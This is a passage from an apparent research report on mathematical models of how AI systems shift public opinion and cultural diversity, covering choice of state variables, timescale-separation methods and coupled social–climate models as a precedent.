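The equation fails if the source can turn opponents neutral and win over neutral people but cannot convert opponents directly. With s = 0.1 per month, the source initially gains two percentage points per month in the population with three groups and nothing in the one with two camps. Both populations have x = 0.6, so the model would have to track the neutral share as well.

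A source's effect can also depend on who talks to whom. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, used language models to simulate groups of people discussing 50 controversial statements over seven rounds. In some runs, each simulated person also consulted a separate language model. When that model was told to stay neutral, it changed the average final rating by 0.123 points on a five-point scale in groups of similar people, but by only 0.069 in mixed groups. They suggest that similar people push one another towards extreme views, which leaves a neutral model more to correct.

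The comparison is imperfect because the groups of similar people had four members and the mixed ones had seven. Both figures also average absolute differences, so chance variation between runs counts as influence. The comparison still gives a plausible reason why x alone may not determine how fast x changes.

### Diversity

The case for keeping diversity is that it may fall before a loss of influence becomes irreversible, and that measuring it doesn't require naming a dominant source. If five AI systems with similar training narrowed what people think, diversity would fall even though no single source would be dominant.

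In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 language-model agents that repeatedly consulted an authority, another language model that read all the agents' beliefs and broadcast a summary. One topic was whether people would remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure to her own ideals because she did not step down when ill. Opinions on this topic started in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. Diversity fell along the way, so Qiu and colleagues propose this fall as an early sign of lock-in.

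They then looked for the same sign in 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models. Entropy treats two nearly identical ideas as completely different, so they arranged the concepts in users' messages in a tree and defined

$$D_{\text{lineage}} = 1 - \frac{\ln \big\langle |T|/|T_{uv}| \big\rangle}{\ln |T|},$$

where |T| is the number of concepts in the tree, $|T_{uv}|$ is the size of the smallest cluster that contains both of two randomly chosen concepts, and the brackets average over such pairs. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, if every pair falls within a cluster of 100, the result is 0.5.

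For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, this measure fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. Among the most active users, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues regard this as early evidence and call for randomized trials. The messages record what people ask a chatbot about, which may differ from what they believe.

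Diversity fails the first test because its current value doesn't determine even whether it will rise or fall. It is 1.96 both in the population with two camps and in the one where the source is in the minority, but if the source converts people, diversity falls in the first and rises in the second. If a source raises x from 25% to 75% in a population with two opinions, diversity rises from 1.75 to 2 and then falls back to 1.75. An equation for D therefore needs x as well.

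Measurement is also difficult. A common method converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and averages the similarity over pairs of texts. In an earlier study by Liu, this method suggested that conservatives, but not liberals, began to write more alike after ChatGPT appeared. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined 6.06 million Reddit comments and found that this result came mainly from a change in comment length. Keeping 150 words of each comment instead of ten raised the similarity by eight times the reported effect. Replacing every comment with a random one of equal length reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. When Liu and Shu compared only comments of similar length, the difference disappeared.

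The choice of aggregate also depends on which kind of diversity a researcher measures. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) compared entries to Kaggle programming contests from 2019 to mid-2026. The wording of the code became more alike, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches did. A coupled model needs a measure of opinion diversity, and studies of wording are weak evidence about that.

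### Polarization

Of the three candidates, only variance depends on how far apart people's opinions are. It helps predict how many people a source can still win over when persuasion works in steps. In the models with opinions on a scale, the mean and variance can also form a closed pair of equations, and nonlinear responses to individual opinions depend on the variance.

Variance alone does poorly on the fourth test. A source that converts all its opponents reduces polarization to zero, and so does a public debate that ends in a compromise. A coupled model that treated falling polarization as recovery would count the first case as a success. Variance also doesn't show whether opponents ever meet. The model would need the density of active links for that.

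Researchers who study AI and writing measure diversity with a formula similar to the one used here for polarization. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, define "quadratic diversity" as half the average squared distance between two authors' styles. For opinions on a single scale, this is the variance, so a fall in quadratic diversity would count as a fall in polarization here.

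### An experiment with people and AI agents

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) studied how groups settle on a shared way of describing something when some members are AI agents. Each group had 24 members, of whom 0%, 12.5%, 33.3%, 50% or 75% were agents running on the same language model. In each of 40 rounds, members were randomly paired. Both partners wrote one sentence describing the same abstract shape, then saw each other's sentence and a similarity score that affected their pay. People knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not which partners were.

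| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.725 |

Diversity, which falls as similarity rises, is almost the same at 12.5% and 75% AI, but the two groups were very different. With 75% AI, people moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape much more than the agents moved towards theirs. With 12.5%, the agents seemed to adapt more than the people did, but three agents are too few to be sure. The 12.5% group compared the shape to familiar things such as a sitting rabbit, while the 75% group listed triangles and squares. The average score for comparing the shape to familiar things, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.80 at 12.5% AI to 0.05 at 75%. Between 12.5% and 33.3% AI, diversity rose even though the agents were gaining influence.

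People's satisfaction did not track the consensus. They agreed less with the group's final description when most members were AI agents than when few were, and they had adopted wording they did not particularly like.

Judging by the participant numbers, this small experiment had one group for each share of AI, with only six people in the last, so ordinary differences between groups could explain part of the rise and fall. Chen and colleagues also measured similarity with embeddings, and differences in sentence length may have affected the results. When they repeated the 33.3% condition with a weaker language model, similarity was 0.725 instead of 0.53, so a coupled model should not use these percentages as general thresholds. The experiment does show that two groups can reach about the same degree of consensus with different sides leading it.

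### Expressed and private opinions

If people can adopt a position without liking it, a single x is ambiguous. In *Targeting Behavior or Intention?*, Kamińska, Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron (2026) give each agent an expressed opinion, which others see, and a private one. Agents sometimes say what they privately think, and sometimes go along with a few contacts who all agree. An agent's private opinion can change at random, or it can change to match the agent's expressed opinion when those contacts all express the same one. An outside campaign can act on either opinion.

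Let $x_e$ be the share of agents who express the source's position and $x_p$ the share who privately hold it. Suppose $x_e$ = 0.6 in two populations, but $x_p$ is 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Agents consult three contacts, ignore them 20% of the time and update their private opinion in 10% of cases. Each round gives every agent one update on average. Under the model's equations, without any campaign, the expressed share initially rises by 17 percentage points per round in the first population and falls by 24 in the second. Expressed alignment therefore fails the first test unless the model also tracks private opinion.

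The full model needs a third variable, the share of people whose expressed and private opinions conflict. If 60% express a position and 40% privately hold it, this share could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Kamińska and colleagues found that when few people already expressed the position, a campaign aimed at expressed opinions raised expressed support more than one aimed at private opinions. When most people already expressed it, the campaign aimed at private opinions raised both expressed and private support more. These results come from a model in which everyone can meet everyone, and they have not yet been compared with how people respond to real campaigns.

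AI can act on expressed opinions directly, by writing people's texts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that extensive use of AI caused a 70% change in the stance of essays, from for or against to neutral. Suppose half the opponents in the population with two camps let AI write their posts, and the posts come out neutral. The posts are now 60% in favour, 20% neutral and 20% opposed. Measured from the posts, diversity rises from 1.96 to 2.59 and variance falls from 0.96 to 0.64, although nobody has changed their mind and a secret ballot would still give the old result.

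### A rich culture with little influence

Diversity could also stay high while people lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which human culture flourishes more than ever but becomes marginal. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and reach wider audiences, while their cultures have little influence in the states where they live. Suppose the diversity of human-made art, measured by the number of styles, doubles while its share of what people read and watch falls from 90% to 10%. People would then have much less say in what culture becomes, despite the greater diversity.

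Including AI-made works in the measure would not help, since they might be diverse too. Alignment could also fail to show the change, because people's answers to a fixed question may stay the same. The human share of cultural output does change in this example, but it is not an opinion, so a model of this form of disempowerment needs it as a separate variable.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that homogenization is itself a route to disempowerment. If AI systems offer too few stories and perspectives, people become less able to imagine alternatives, and many such small losses add up. This is compatible with the example from Kulveit and colleagues. So a fall in diversity is a reason to worry, but stable diversity does not rule out disempowerment. Rios-Sialer also argues that diversity has meaning only relative to a context, so the modeller has to decide which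 differences between opinions matter before measuring diversity.

*Memetic Capture* raises a problem for surveys. Culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it, so people whose values AI has changed may not feel they have lost anything. A survey question about loss of control could therefore miss the change. Repeating a question about a specific position would still detect a shift in x, even if nobody minded it. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants were less satisfied in the group with the most AI, which gives some reason to think people sometimes notice. But those participants knew that AI might be present and saw the result within one session, whereas a cultural shift could take a generation.

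### Sources that follow their audience

High alignment does not show that the source persuaded anyone. An AI system may have learned its position from its users, or users may have chosen a system that already agreed with them. Thejaswi and colleagues track two separate quantities for this reason:

$$D_{JS} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} JS(p_i,p_j), \qquad M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i JS(p_i,q_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the writing style of author i, $q_i$ is the style of the language model that author uses, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical styles. $D_{JS}$ measures diversity among authors, and a low M means authors are closely aligned with their models.

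In their theory, an author with preferred style $r_i$ ends up at $(1-\lambda)r_i + \lambda q_i$, where λ is the strength of conformity. The same formula can describe opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose preferred opinions average 0, λ = 0.5 and everyone uses the same AI system. If the system always argues for 1, the average opinion moves to 0.5. If the system learns equally from all its users, it settles at their average, and the average opinion stays at 0. The variance falls to a quarter of its original value in both cases, so we can't tell from the variance whether the system pulled users toward its own position or learned its position from them.

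If each user has a personal system that learns partly from that user, more of the variance remains. With two thirds of the feedback coming from the user and the rest from the whole population, 56% remains. If all the feedback comes from the user, everyone keeps their preferred opinion and every system copies it exactly, so alignment between each person and their AI system is perfect even though the systems have had no lasting influence.

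A source that follows its audience can still do harm. Qiu and colleagues also analysed a mathematical model in which N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity and consult one AI system, which learns from their estimates. Let $\tau_1$ be the weight the system gives to each person's belief and $\tau_2$ the weight each person gives to the system's. The group becomes locked into a false belief if

$$(N-1)\,\tau_1\tau_2 > 1.$$

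With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1. People treat the system's answer as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. The group can then no longer learn from new observations, even though the system initially favors no opinion.

Conversely, people may follow a source for good reasons. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that deferring to AI is not in itself disempowering, but becomes so if it leads people to misperceive reality or make value judgments that are not authentically theirs. A high x would not be a sign of lost control if it resulted from an AI system giving accurate medical advice.

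### Measuring influence directly

We can measure the source's causal influence as $x - x_0$, where $x$ is the share who hold the position and $x_0$ is the share who would hold it if the source did not exist. In the running model with a = 0.05 and s = 0.1 per month, $x$ settles at 0.75 with the source and 0.5 without it, so the influence is 0.25. If a population would reach 75% through its own leaning alone, the influence is zero.

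Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a similar comparison for one person and one AI adviser. With probability ε the person acts as the adviser suggests, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The adviser's effect on the next action is ε multiplied by the difference between the suggestion and the person's usual choice. If the two are the same, the effect is zero, but following the advice can still build reliance. Without any decay, ε grows according to

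$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \eta(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

where η is how strongly each message builds reliance. With η = 0.01 and no reliance at the start, ε reaches 63% after 100 messages. The adviser has not changed anything yet, but it could now redirect most of what the person does. Measuring past influence would miss this. The formula also leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own, as Oberman notes.

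Estimating causal influence requires far more data than estimating alignment. A poll of 1,000 people measures x to within about three percentage points. An experiment comparing people with and without the source needs about 9,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Copying causes a more serious problem. In the earlier example, where a source reaches half of a population and everyone copies everyone, 67.6% of the people it reaches hold its position in equilibrium, compared with 64.7% of the others. An experimenter who compared the two halves would find an influence of 2.9 percentage points. But the source has raised the share of the whole population that holds its position from 50% to 66.2%, because the people it reached passed the position on to the rest. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to withhold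 the source from whole communities that have little contact with those that still use it. Few communities would agree to give up a widely used AI system for long enough.

In a simulation, the comparison requires only one more run with the source turned off, which is how Grisold and Schneider measured influence. However, the result depends on the switching rules being right.

### Choosing variables for a coupled model

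Causal influence compares two histories, so it works better as a model output than as a state variable. The coupled model can keep x as its state variable and calculate the influence by comparing a run with the source to a run without it. Experimental evidence then enters the model through s(K), the strength of the source at each level of AI's economic share K.

For most purposes, x should be private alignment, because people act on their private views when nobody is watching. Expressed alignment should have its own equation if AI writes much of what people post, or if people fear disagreeing in public. Variance is worth adding when persuasion works in steps or when other equations respond nonlinearly to opinions.

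Diversity is more useful as a diagnostic. The modeller can calculate it from the agent simulations to check whether any opinion is about to lose its last supporters, which an equation for x would not show.

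## Removing fast opinion dynamics from slow economic and political equations

If opinions settle within months while the economy takes decades to change, x stays close to its equilibrium for the current economy, and a formula for that equilibrium can replace the differential equation for x in the coupled model. Physicists call this adiabatic elimination, and it leaves a smaller model that is easier to analyse. But if opinions change too slowly or have more than one equilibrium, the smaller model can behave very differently from the original.

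### The procedure

Take the running model with a = 0.1 per year and a source whose strength grows with AI's economic share, s = 0.4K per year. Suppose also that K grows faster when more people hold the source's position, because they oppose limits on AI. With a constant g for the speed of this growth, the fast and slow equations are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a(1-2x) + 0.4K(1-x), \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = g\,x\,(1-K).$$

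The modeller first holds K fixed and solves dx/dt = 0, which gives

$$x^*(K) = \frac{1+4K}{2+4K}.$$

At K = 0.5, alignment settles at 0.75. The next step is to check that this equilibrium is stable. A small deviation from it shrinks at the rate r = 2a + 0.4K, which is 0.4 per year, so the relaxation time is 1/r = 2.5 years. (With several fast variables, the modeller linearises their equations around the equilibrium and checks that all eigenvalues have negative real parts.) Substituting x* into the slow equation then leaves a model with one variable:

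$$\frac{dK}{dt} = g\,(1-K)\,\frac{1+4K}{2+4K}.$$

The last step is to estimate the error. While K rises, the equilibrium moves and x follows behind it. The gap stops growing when x moves as fast as its equilibrium does, so

$$\text{lag} \approx \frac{1}{r}\,\frac{dx^*}{dK}\,\frac{dK}{dt}.$$

At K = 0.5, dx*/dK is 0.25. If K rises by 0.05 a year, the estimated lag is 2.5 × 0.25 × 0.05, or about 0.03. If K rises by 0.4 a year, the lag is about 0.25.

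Solving the fast equation exactly tests these estimates. Suppose K rises steadily from zero and x starts at 50%. If K rises by 0.05 a year, x is 70% when K reaches 0.5. The true lag is 5 percentage points, somewhat more than estimated, because opinion responded more slowly in earlier years, when the source was weaker. Using 75% instead of 70% makes K grow 7% too fast, a small error compared with the uncertainty about g. If K rises by 0.4 a year, x is only 55% when K reaches 0.5, and using 75% makes K grow 35% too fast. Elimination fails in this case because AI's share would go from 0 to 100% in 2.5 years, which is only one relaxation time of opinion.

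### Conditions for a valid substitution

Theorems by Tikhonov and Fenichel give conditions under which the substitution works. The equations must be smooth, and the ratio ε of the fast timescale to the slow one must be small. For every value of the slow variables, the fast variables need an equilibrium at which deviations shrink at a rate clearly above zero, and the population must start where that equilibrium attracts it. According to *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems*, the fast variable then comes within a distance of order ε of its equilibrium in a time of order ε|log ε|, and stays there as long as the equilibrium remains attracting. *Emergent Higher-Order Structure from Fast Adaptive Networks* (2026) adds that the reduced equation describes the long-run motion from a whole region of starting points, after a short initial adjustment. A coupled model can therefore start from a slightly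 inaccurate opinion poll without lasting harm.

The theorems do not establish how small ε must be for a particular model. *Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory* (2026) derives an explicit limit on the speed of the slow variable. The limit is stricter if the fast equilibrium depends strongly on the slow variable or if the slow equation is sensitive to errors in the fast one, and looser if the fast variable settles quickly. The lag formula includes two of these factors, the equilibrium's dependence on the slow variable (dx*/dK) and the settling rate (r). At K = 0, dx*/dK is 1 and r is 0.2, so the estimated lag for a given rise in K is eight times as large as at K = 0.5. Elimination is least accurate early on, when AI's share is still small.

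### Averaging over a fluctuating public

If opinion keeps fluctuating randomly, x has no fixed value to substitute into the slow equation. Aoki and Kaneko (2013), in *Slow Stochastic Switching by Collective Chaos of Fast Elements*, explain that elimination suits fast variables that settle to a fixed value, while averaging also works for those that keep changing. To average, the modeller holds K fixed, finds the long-run distribution of x, and takes the mean of the slow equation over that distribution.

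In the running model, averaging gives a different result from elimination only if the slow equation is nonlinear in x. Take K = 0.5, an effective population of 100 and a copying rate of 12 per year. The mean of x is still 0.75, but its standard deviation is 0.21, and x is below one half about 14% of the time. Suppose a parliament restricts AI whenever a majority rejects the source's position. Elimination predicts no restrictions, while averaging predicts restrictions about 14% of the time. Averaging requires K to change little over the several relaxation times that x takes to move through its distribution.

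Averaging still discards fluctuations, which can matter for the economy. *Endogenous business cycles via state-dependent saving and noise-induced metastability* (Yuan, Brannan and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with slow capital and fast, noisy saving behaviour. The noise has the same form as the noise in x, fading at both ends of the range. Saving rises with capital along an S-shaped curve. If the curve is steep enough, balanced growth becomes unstable and the economy settles into either expansion or contraction. Random changes in saving occasionally switch it between the two. But average saving behaviour at a given level of capital lies exactly on the S-shaped curve, so an averaged model would stay in expansion or contraction forever.

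A modeller can put the fluctuations back as noise in the slow equation. If x enters that equation with coefficient b and fluctuates with variance V, then over long periods its fluctuations act like independent random steps with variance 2b²V/r per year. With b = 0.05 per year and the values above, these fluctuations alone would typically move K by about 0.1 in 25 years.

### Slowing down and jumping at tipping points

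In the running model, x always returns to its equilibrium at a rate of at least 2a. But conformist populations respond more and more slowly near a tipping point. Under the tanh rule, deviations shrink at the rate 1 − β(1 − m²), which is zero at the tipping point. With β = 2 and a population in the lower state, raising the bias b from 0.2 to 0.26, just below the critical value of 0.27, reduces this rate from 0.52 to 0.18 and makes the equilibrium almost five times as sensitive to b. For the same speed of change in b, the estimated lag is then 14 times as large. *A survey on the blow-up method for fast-slow systems* (2019) notes that Fenichel's theorem does not cover tipping points and describes a separate technique for analysing them. For a coupled model, keeping the differential equation for x is simpler.

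Where a population has two stable states, x*(K) has two values, so a reduced model must record which state the population is in and switch to the other when the current one disappears.

*Epidemic Propagation under Evolutionary Behavioral Dynamics* (Satapathi, Dhar and colleagues, 2022) shows how a reduced equation can fail at such jumps, using a model of an epidemic in which people decide whether to protect themselves. With the paper's parameters, protection is worthwhile only when more than 17% of the population is infected. Without protection, infections would rise to 33%, and with full protection they would die out. The reduced equation assumes that behaviour changes much faster than the disease, so everyone protects themselves above 17% and nobody does below it, and infections move to 17% and stay there. The full model eventually settles at the same level, but only after large oscillations,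 which were larger when behaviour was faster. This is probably because people in the model copy one another. When nearly everyone protects themselves, there are few unprotected people to copy, so most people keep protecting themselves long after infections have fallen below the threshold. At the threshold, any level of protection is an equilibrium, so the stability condition fails where the reduced equation predicts that the epidemic will settle.

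They also studied the opposite case, in which the disease is faster. As people gradually drop their precautions, the disease-free state becomes unstable. Infections then rise immediately in the reduced equation, but in the full model they stay near zero for some time before jumping, because at the threshold the epidemic grows more slowly than behaviour changes. Similarly, a coupled model could predict an opinion's comeback too early if the opinion spreads only by contact and has almost no supporters. Spontaneous switching or a dominant source would shorten the delay by supplying new supporters.

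### Lost oscillations

A model with a single equation dK/dt = F(K) cannot produce cycles, because in a cycle K would have to both rise and fall through the same value, and F(K) has only one sign at each value. Eliminating one of two variables can therefore remove a cycle that the full model has.

Couthures, Bizyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Bifurcation analysis of an opinion dynamics model coupled with an environmental dynamics*, give an example. People's opinions affect the environment, and people respond to its state as well as to their neighbours' opinions. When damage is high they become more protective, and when it is low they become less so. If everyone holds the same opinion p, the model is

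$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -p - w\tanh(3e) + (1-w)\tanh(3p), \qquad \frac{de}{dt} = -0.2\,e + p,$$

where e is environmental damage relative to a threshold and w is the weight people give to the environment instead of their neighbours. For w between about 0.25 and 0.59, opinion and environment go through a stable cycle.

For w = 0.5, a modeller who treats the environment as fast sets e = 5p, and the resulting equation for p takes every population to a neutral opinion, with no cycle. This is right only if the neutral state is stable, which for these values requires the environment's time constant to be less than 0.4 times that of opinion, according to the condition that Couthures and colleagues derive for the start of oscillations. Treating opinion as fast instead gives two stable opinions at moderate levels of damage. The cycle then appears as a series of jumps between them, provided the reduced model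 includes a rule for jumping.

Cycles are a concern when one variable counteracts the other, for example if a growing AI sector turns the public against AI. They are less likely when the two reinforce each other. In *Corruption as a self-sustained collective state in political systems* (Crokidakis and Filho, 2026), corruption and the networks that protect it strengthen each other, and the two equations provably have no cycles. The model also contains a variable for the concentration of political power, which depends on corruption but does not affect it. A modeller can leave such a variable out and calculate it afterwards, however fast it changes.

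### Fast fluctuations that drive slow switching

Aoki and Kaneko found that chaos can produce correlated fluctuations, which do not cancel out in a large population. Their model has one slow element and many fast ones that randomly activate or inhibit one another. For some values of the slow variable, the fast elements move chaotically. In one example, the slow variable switched unpredictably between several patterns of change unless the fast elements were more than about 200,000 times as fast as the slow one. Multiplying the number of fast elements by up to 64 did not make the switching rarer, because the elements stayed correlated.

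In *How Fast Elements can Affect Slow Dynamics*, Fujimoto and Kaneko connected chaotic oscillators in a chain, with the fastest 100 times as fast as the slowest. With only those two in the chain, changing a parameter of the fast one did not affect the slow one. With roughly seven to eleven oscillators, so that each was at most about twice as fast as the next, the effect passed along the chain and altered the slowest oscillator's behaviour. This happened only if neighbouring oscillators were strongly correlated, the parameter change shifted the fastest one to a different kind of motion, and that shift could spread to the others.

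Culture may well have such intermediate speeds, since daily news, monthly opinions and yearly changes in norms affect one another. However, nobody has shown that human opinion is chaotic in this sense, so these results justify checking a reduced model against the full one rather than avoiding elimination altogether.

### Whether culture is the fast part

Researchers have justified both orderings, sometimes for the same pair of variables. Alutto, Zino and colleagues (2026), in *On a Co-evolving Opinion-Leadership Model in Social Networks*, study agents who become leaders by holding strong opinions and lose leadership if they disagree too much with their contacts. The more leadership agents have, the more they hold to their initial opinion. In offline communities, they argue, people quickly adjust what they say, while leadership depends on a reputation that takes longer to build. Online, someone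 can become an influencer very quickly while opinions on particular issues stay stable. They therefore eliminate opinion in the first case and leadership in the second. When leadership is fast, it settles at

$$y_i = \frac{\rho x_i^2}{\rho x_i^2 + (x_i-\bar x_i)^2},$$

where $x_i$ is the agent's opinion on a scale from −1 to 1, $\bar x_i$ is the average opinion of its contacts, and ρ is the rate at which strong opinions build leadership divided by the rate at which disagreement erodes it. With ρ = 1, an agent at 0.8 whose contacts average 0.4 has a leadership of 0.8.

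Their equations also show that the same variable can be fast for some agents and slow for others. An agent's leadership settles at a rate that depends on how strong its opinion is and how much it disagrees with its contacts. For an agent with an opinion of 0.05 whose contacts average zero, that rate is 160 times lower than in the previous example. In one of their simulations, a nearly neutral agent's leadership settled much more slowly than the others'. Average speeds can therefore be misleading if undecided people affect the outcome.

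In *Coupling the socio-economic and ecological dynamics of cyanobacteria* (Heggerud, Wang and Lewis, 2021), social change is slower than ecological change. Bacteria in a polluted lake respond within days or weeks, while people reconsider how much they pollute only about once every 1,000 days. Replacing the ecology with its equilibrium leaves one equation for the share of people who cooperate by polluting less. It has two stable states, one with high cooperation and few bacteria, the other with low cooperation and many bacteria. The reduction also discards the pollution that cooperators still cause, because that term is multiplied by the small parameter ε. The reduced model therefore predicts a lake without bacteria if everyone cooperates, which Heggerud and colleagues recognise as unrealistic. With iron instead of phosphorus as the nutrient, part of the ecology is also slow, and the reduced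 model needs two equations.

Parts of culture also change at different speeds. People plausibly change what they say about AI within weeks, while basic values shift over generations as younger people replace older ones. But these are assumptions, and a model of AI's influence can't just take its timescales from the past. *Memetic Capture* asserts that language models and AI companions act on culture with greater "depth and speed" than recommendation algorithms did, but it measures neither. AI could also speed up economic change. If opinion and the economy both became five times as fast, the ratio of their speeds would stay the same, and eliminating opinion from the equations would work as well as before. If only the economy sped up, opinion might no longer adjust fast enough to be eliminated.

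Since one extra differential equation adds almost no computing time, a modeller who is unsure about the relative speeds should keep x in the model. The version without x is still useful for understanding the results and for checking whether they depend on how fast opinion changes.

### Keeping values and eliminating opinion

A model can treat culture as both fast and slow by giving values their own variable. Let v be the share of people whose values favour the source's position. Suppose people spontaneously return to the opinion that fits their values at rate 2a, and gradually adapt their values to the opinion they hold at a much lower rate u. Then

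$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2a(v-x) + s(1-x), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u(x-v).$$

If v is fixed at one half, the first equation is the running model's. Eliminating opinion gives

$$x^* = \frac{2av+s}{2a+s}, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{u\,s}{2a+s}\,(1-v).$$

With a = 0.1, s = 0.2 and u = 0.02 per year, and v = 0.5 at the start, opinion reaches about 75% within a few years, and eliminating it as a variable ignores a lag of less than one percentage point. Values take 69 years to reach 75%, by which time 87.5% of people hold the source's position. If the source then disappears, opinion falls to about 76% and stays there, because nothing in this model pulls values back. The running model, which has no variable for values, would predict a return to 50%. A source that lasts for generations can therefore change opinion permanently, even though opinion always adjusts quickly.

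It matters whether the slow variable describes individuals or only their average. *Kinetic modeling for evolutionary opinion games with replicator-driven strategies* (Albi, Piu and Reynolds, 2026) gives each person a public opinion, a fixed private conviction and a changing tendency to compromise. If that tendency changes fast, one can replace it with its average. This gives the right mean opinion, but the wrong variance when people still differ in how much they compromise. For example, suppose convictions are evenly split between −1 and 1, and half of each camp never compromises while the other half always does. Without noise, those who never compromise stay at −1 or 1 and the others move to 0, so the variance is 0.5. If everyone had the average tendency and compromised halfway, they would end at −0.5 or 0.5, and the variance would be 0.25.

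*Prospection and dispersal in metapopulations* (Molas and Campos, 2025) models birds choosing nesting sites and separates what individuals do from what they think. Each bird has several criteria, each favouring one site, and updates them by observing other birds. If each bird has far fewer criteria than there are birds, the criteria can be eliminated and the ordinary voter model predicts the time to consensus. If it has far more, consensus takes much longer because each bird's own criteria first have to agree. A country has far more people than any one person has reasons for an opinion, which supports eliminating those reasons, but only on the timescale of consensus, which for a million people can be tens of thousands of years. The result does not show that people's reasons catch up with their behaviour within a few decades.

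The speed of the economy determines which variables a coupled model should keep. If K rises by 0.05 a year, opinion is fast enough to eliminate with a modest error, leaving equations for K and v. If K rises by 0.4 a year, opinion needs its own equation, but the modeller can hold v constant until AI's share reaches its maximum because values barely change before then.

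## Coupled social–climate models as a working precedent

Most climate models take future emissions from a scenario set in advance, so the people in them never respond to warming. Social–climate models replace the scenario with an equation for how many people cut their emissions. Like a model of disempowerment, they have to represent culture with one or two numbers inside a larger system. Researchers have run them many thousands of times, and one group has tested how much detail the opinion part needs.

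### The replicator equation and its link to emissions

Bury, Bauch and Anand (2019), in *Charting pathways to climate change mitigation in a coupled socio-climate model*, divide the population into mitigators, whose share is x, and non-mitigators. Each person samples others at a rate κ, the social learning rate. If the other person's behaviour has a higher payoff, they adopt it with a probability proportional to the difference. Mitigators and non-mitigators meet at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), which leads to the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory:

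$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \kappa\,x(1-x)\big[-\beta + f(T) + \delta(2x-1)\big].$$

Here β is the net cost of mitigation, such as the price of solar panels minus the carbon tax they save. The perceived cost of warming, f(T), is an S-shaped function of temperature. Social norms, with strength δ, reinforce whichever behaviour is in the majority. In the full model, people judge the cost of warming from a projected temperature that extends the trend of the past ten years.

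The link in the other direction is a multiplication:

$$\text{emissions} = \epsilon(t)\,(1-x),$$

where ε(t) is what the world would emit without any mitigators. Emissions then drive a small model of the carbon cycle and global temperature, which feeds back into f(T).

Copying cancels out in the running model but not here, because people switch only to the option with the higher payoff. If β = δ = 1 and 5% of people mitigate, mitigation spreads only if f(T) exceeds 1.9. If f(T) is 3, the share rises from 5% to 50% in about 42 years when κ = 0.05 per year, and in about 11 years when κ = 0.2. Because of the norm term, universal mitigation and no mitigation are both stable whenever f(T) lies between β − δ and β + δ.

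The equation has no spontaneous switching, so a rare behaviour takes a long time to return. With κ = 0.05 and f(T) = 0 for 50 years, the share of mitigators falls from 5% to 0.04%. If f(T) then jumps to 3, the share takes another 97 years to get back to 5%. A culture equation of this form could make lost human practices look almost impossible to revive, unless the modeller adds spontaneous switching.

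In Bury and colleagues' model, the social equation starts from 5% mitigators in 2014. Warming peaked at 2.2°C when social learning was very fast and at 3.5°C when it took about a generation. The coupling also changed the effect of the climate parameters. A slightly weaker sun would cool the planet in the climate model alone, but in the coupled model it led to a higher peak temperature. Temperatures rose more slowly at first, so people had less reason to act, and the extra emissions caused more warming than the weaker sunlight prevented.

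### From extreme weather to climate tipping points

An earlier model, presented by Beckage, Gross and colleagues (2018) in *Linking models of human behaviour and climate alters projected climate change*, left out imitation and assumed that people respond to the extreme temperatures they remember. Across 766,656 runs, warming by 2100 ranged from 3.4 to 6.2°C, compared with 4.9°C in the climate model alone. This 2.8°C range was almost as wide as the 3.5°C range from uncertainty about the physical climate. The wide range depended on people making lasting changes, such as insulating homes. When they made only easily reversed changes, such as driving less, warming ranged from 4.8 to 5.0°C.

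*Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) added politics as a separate step. People support climate policy, oppose it or are neutral, and the balance between these groups gradually changes a carbon price. The stronger the political system's bias towards the status quo, the larger the majority needed to change the price. In 100,000 runs, policy and emissions followed five typical paths, whose average warming by the end of the century ranged from 1.8 to 3.6°C. The responsiveness of political institutions was among the factors that best explained the differences.

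This extra step corrects a weakness of the simpler coupling, in which emissions fall to zero once everyone is a mitigator. Moore and colleagues point out that even the COVID-19 lockdowns cut global CO₂ emissions by only 9–17%. Individuals can do little without policy, and the same probably applies to people who want to limit AI's role in the economy.

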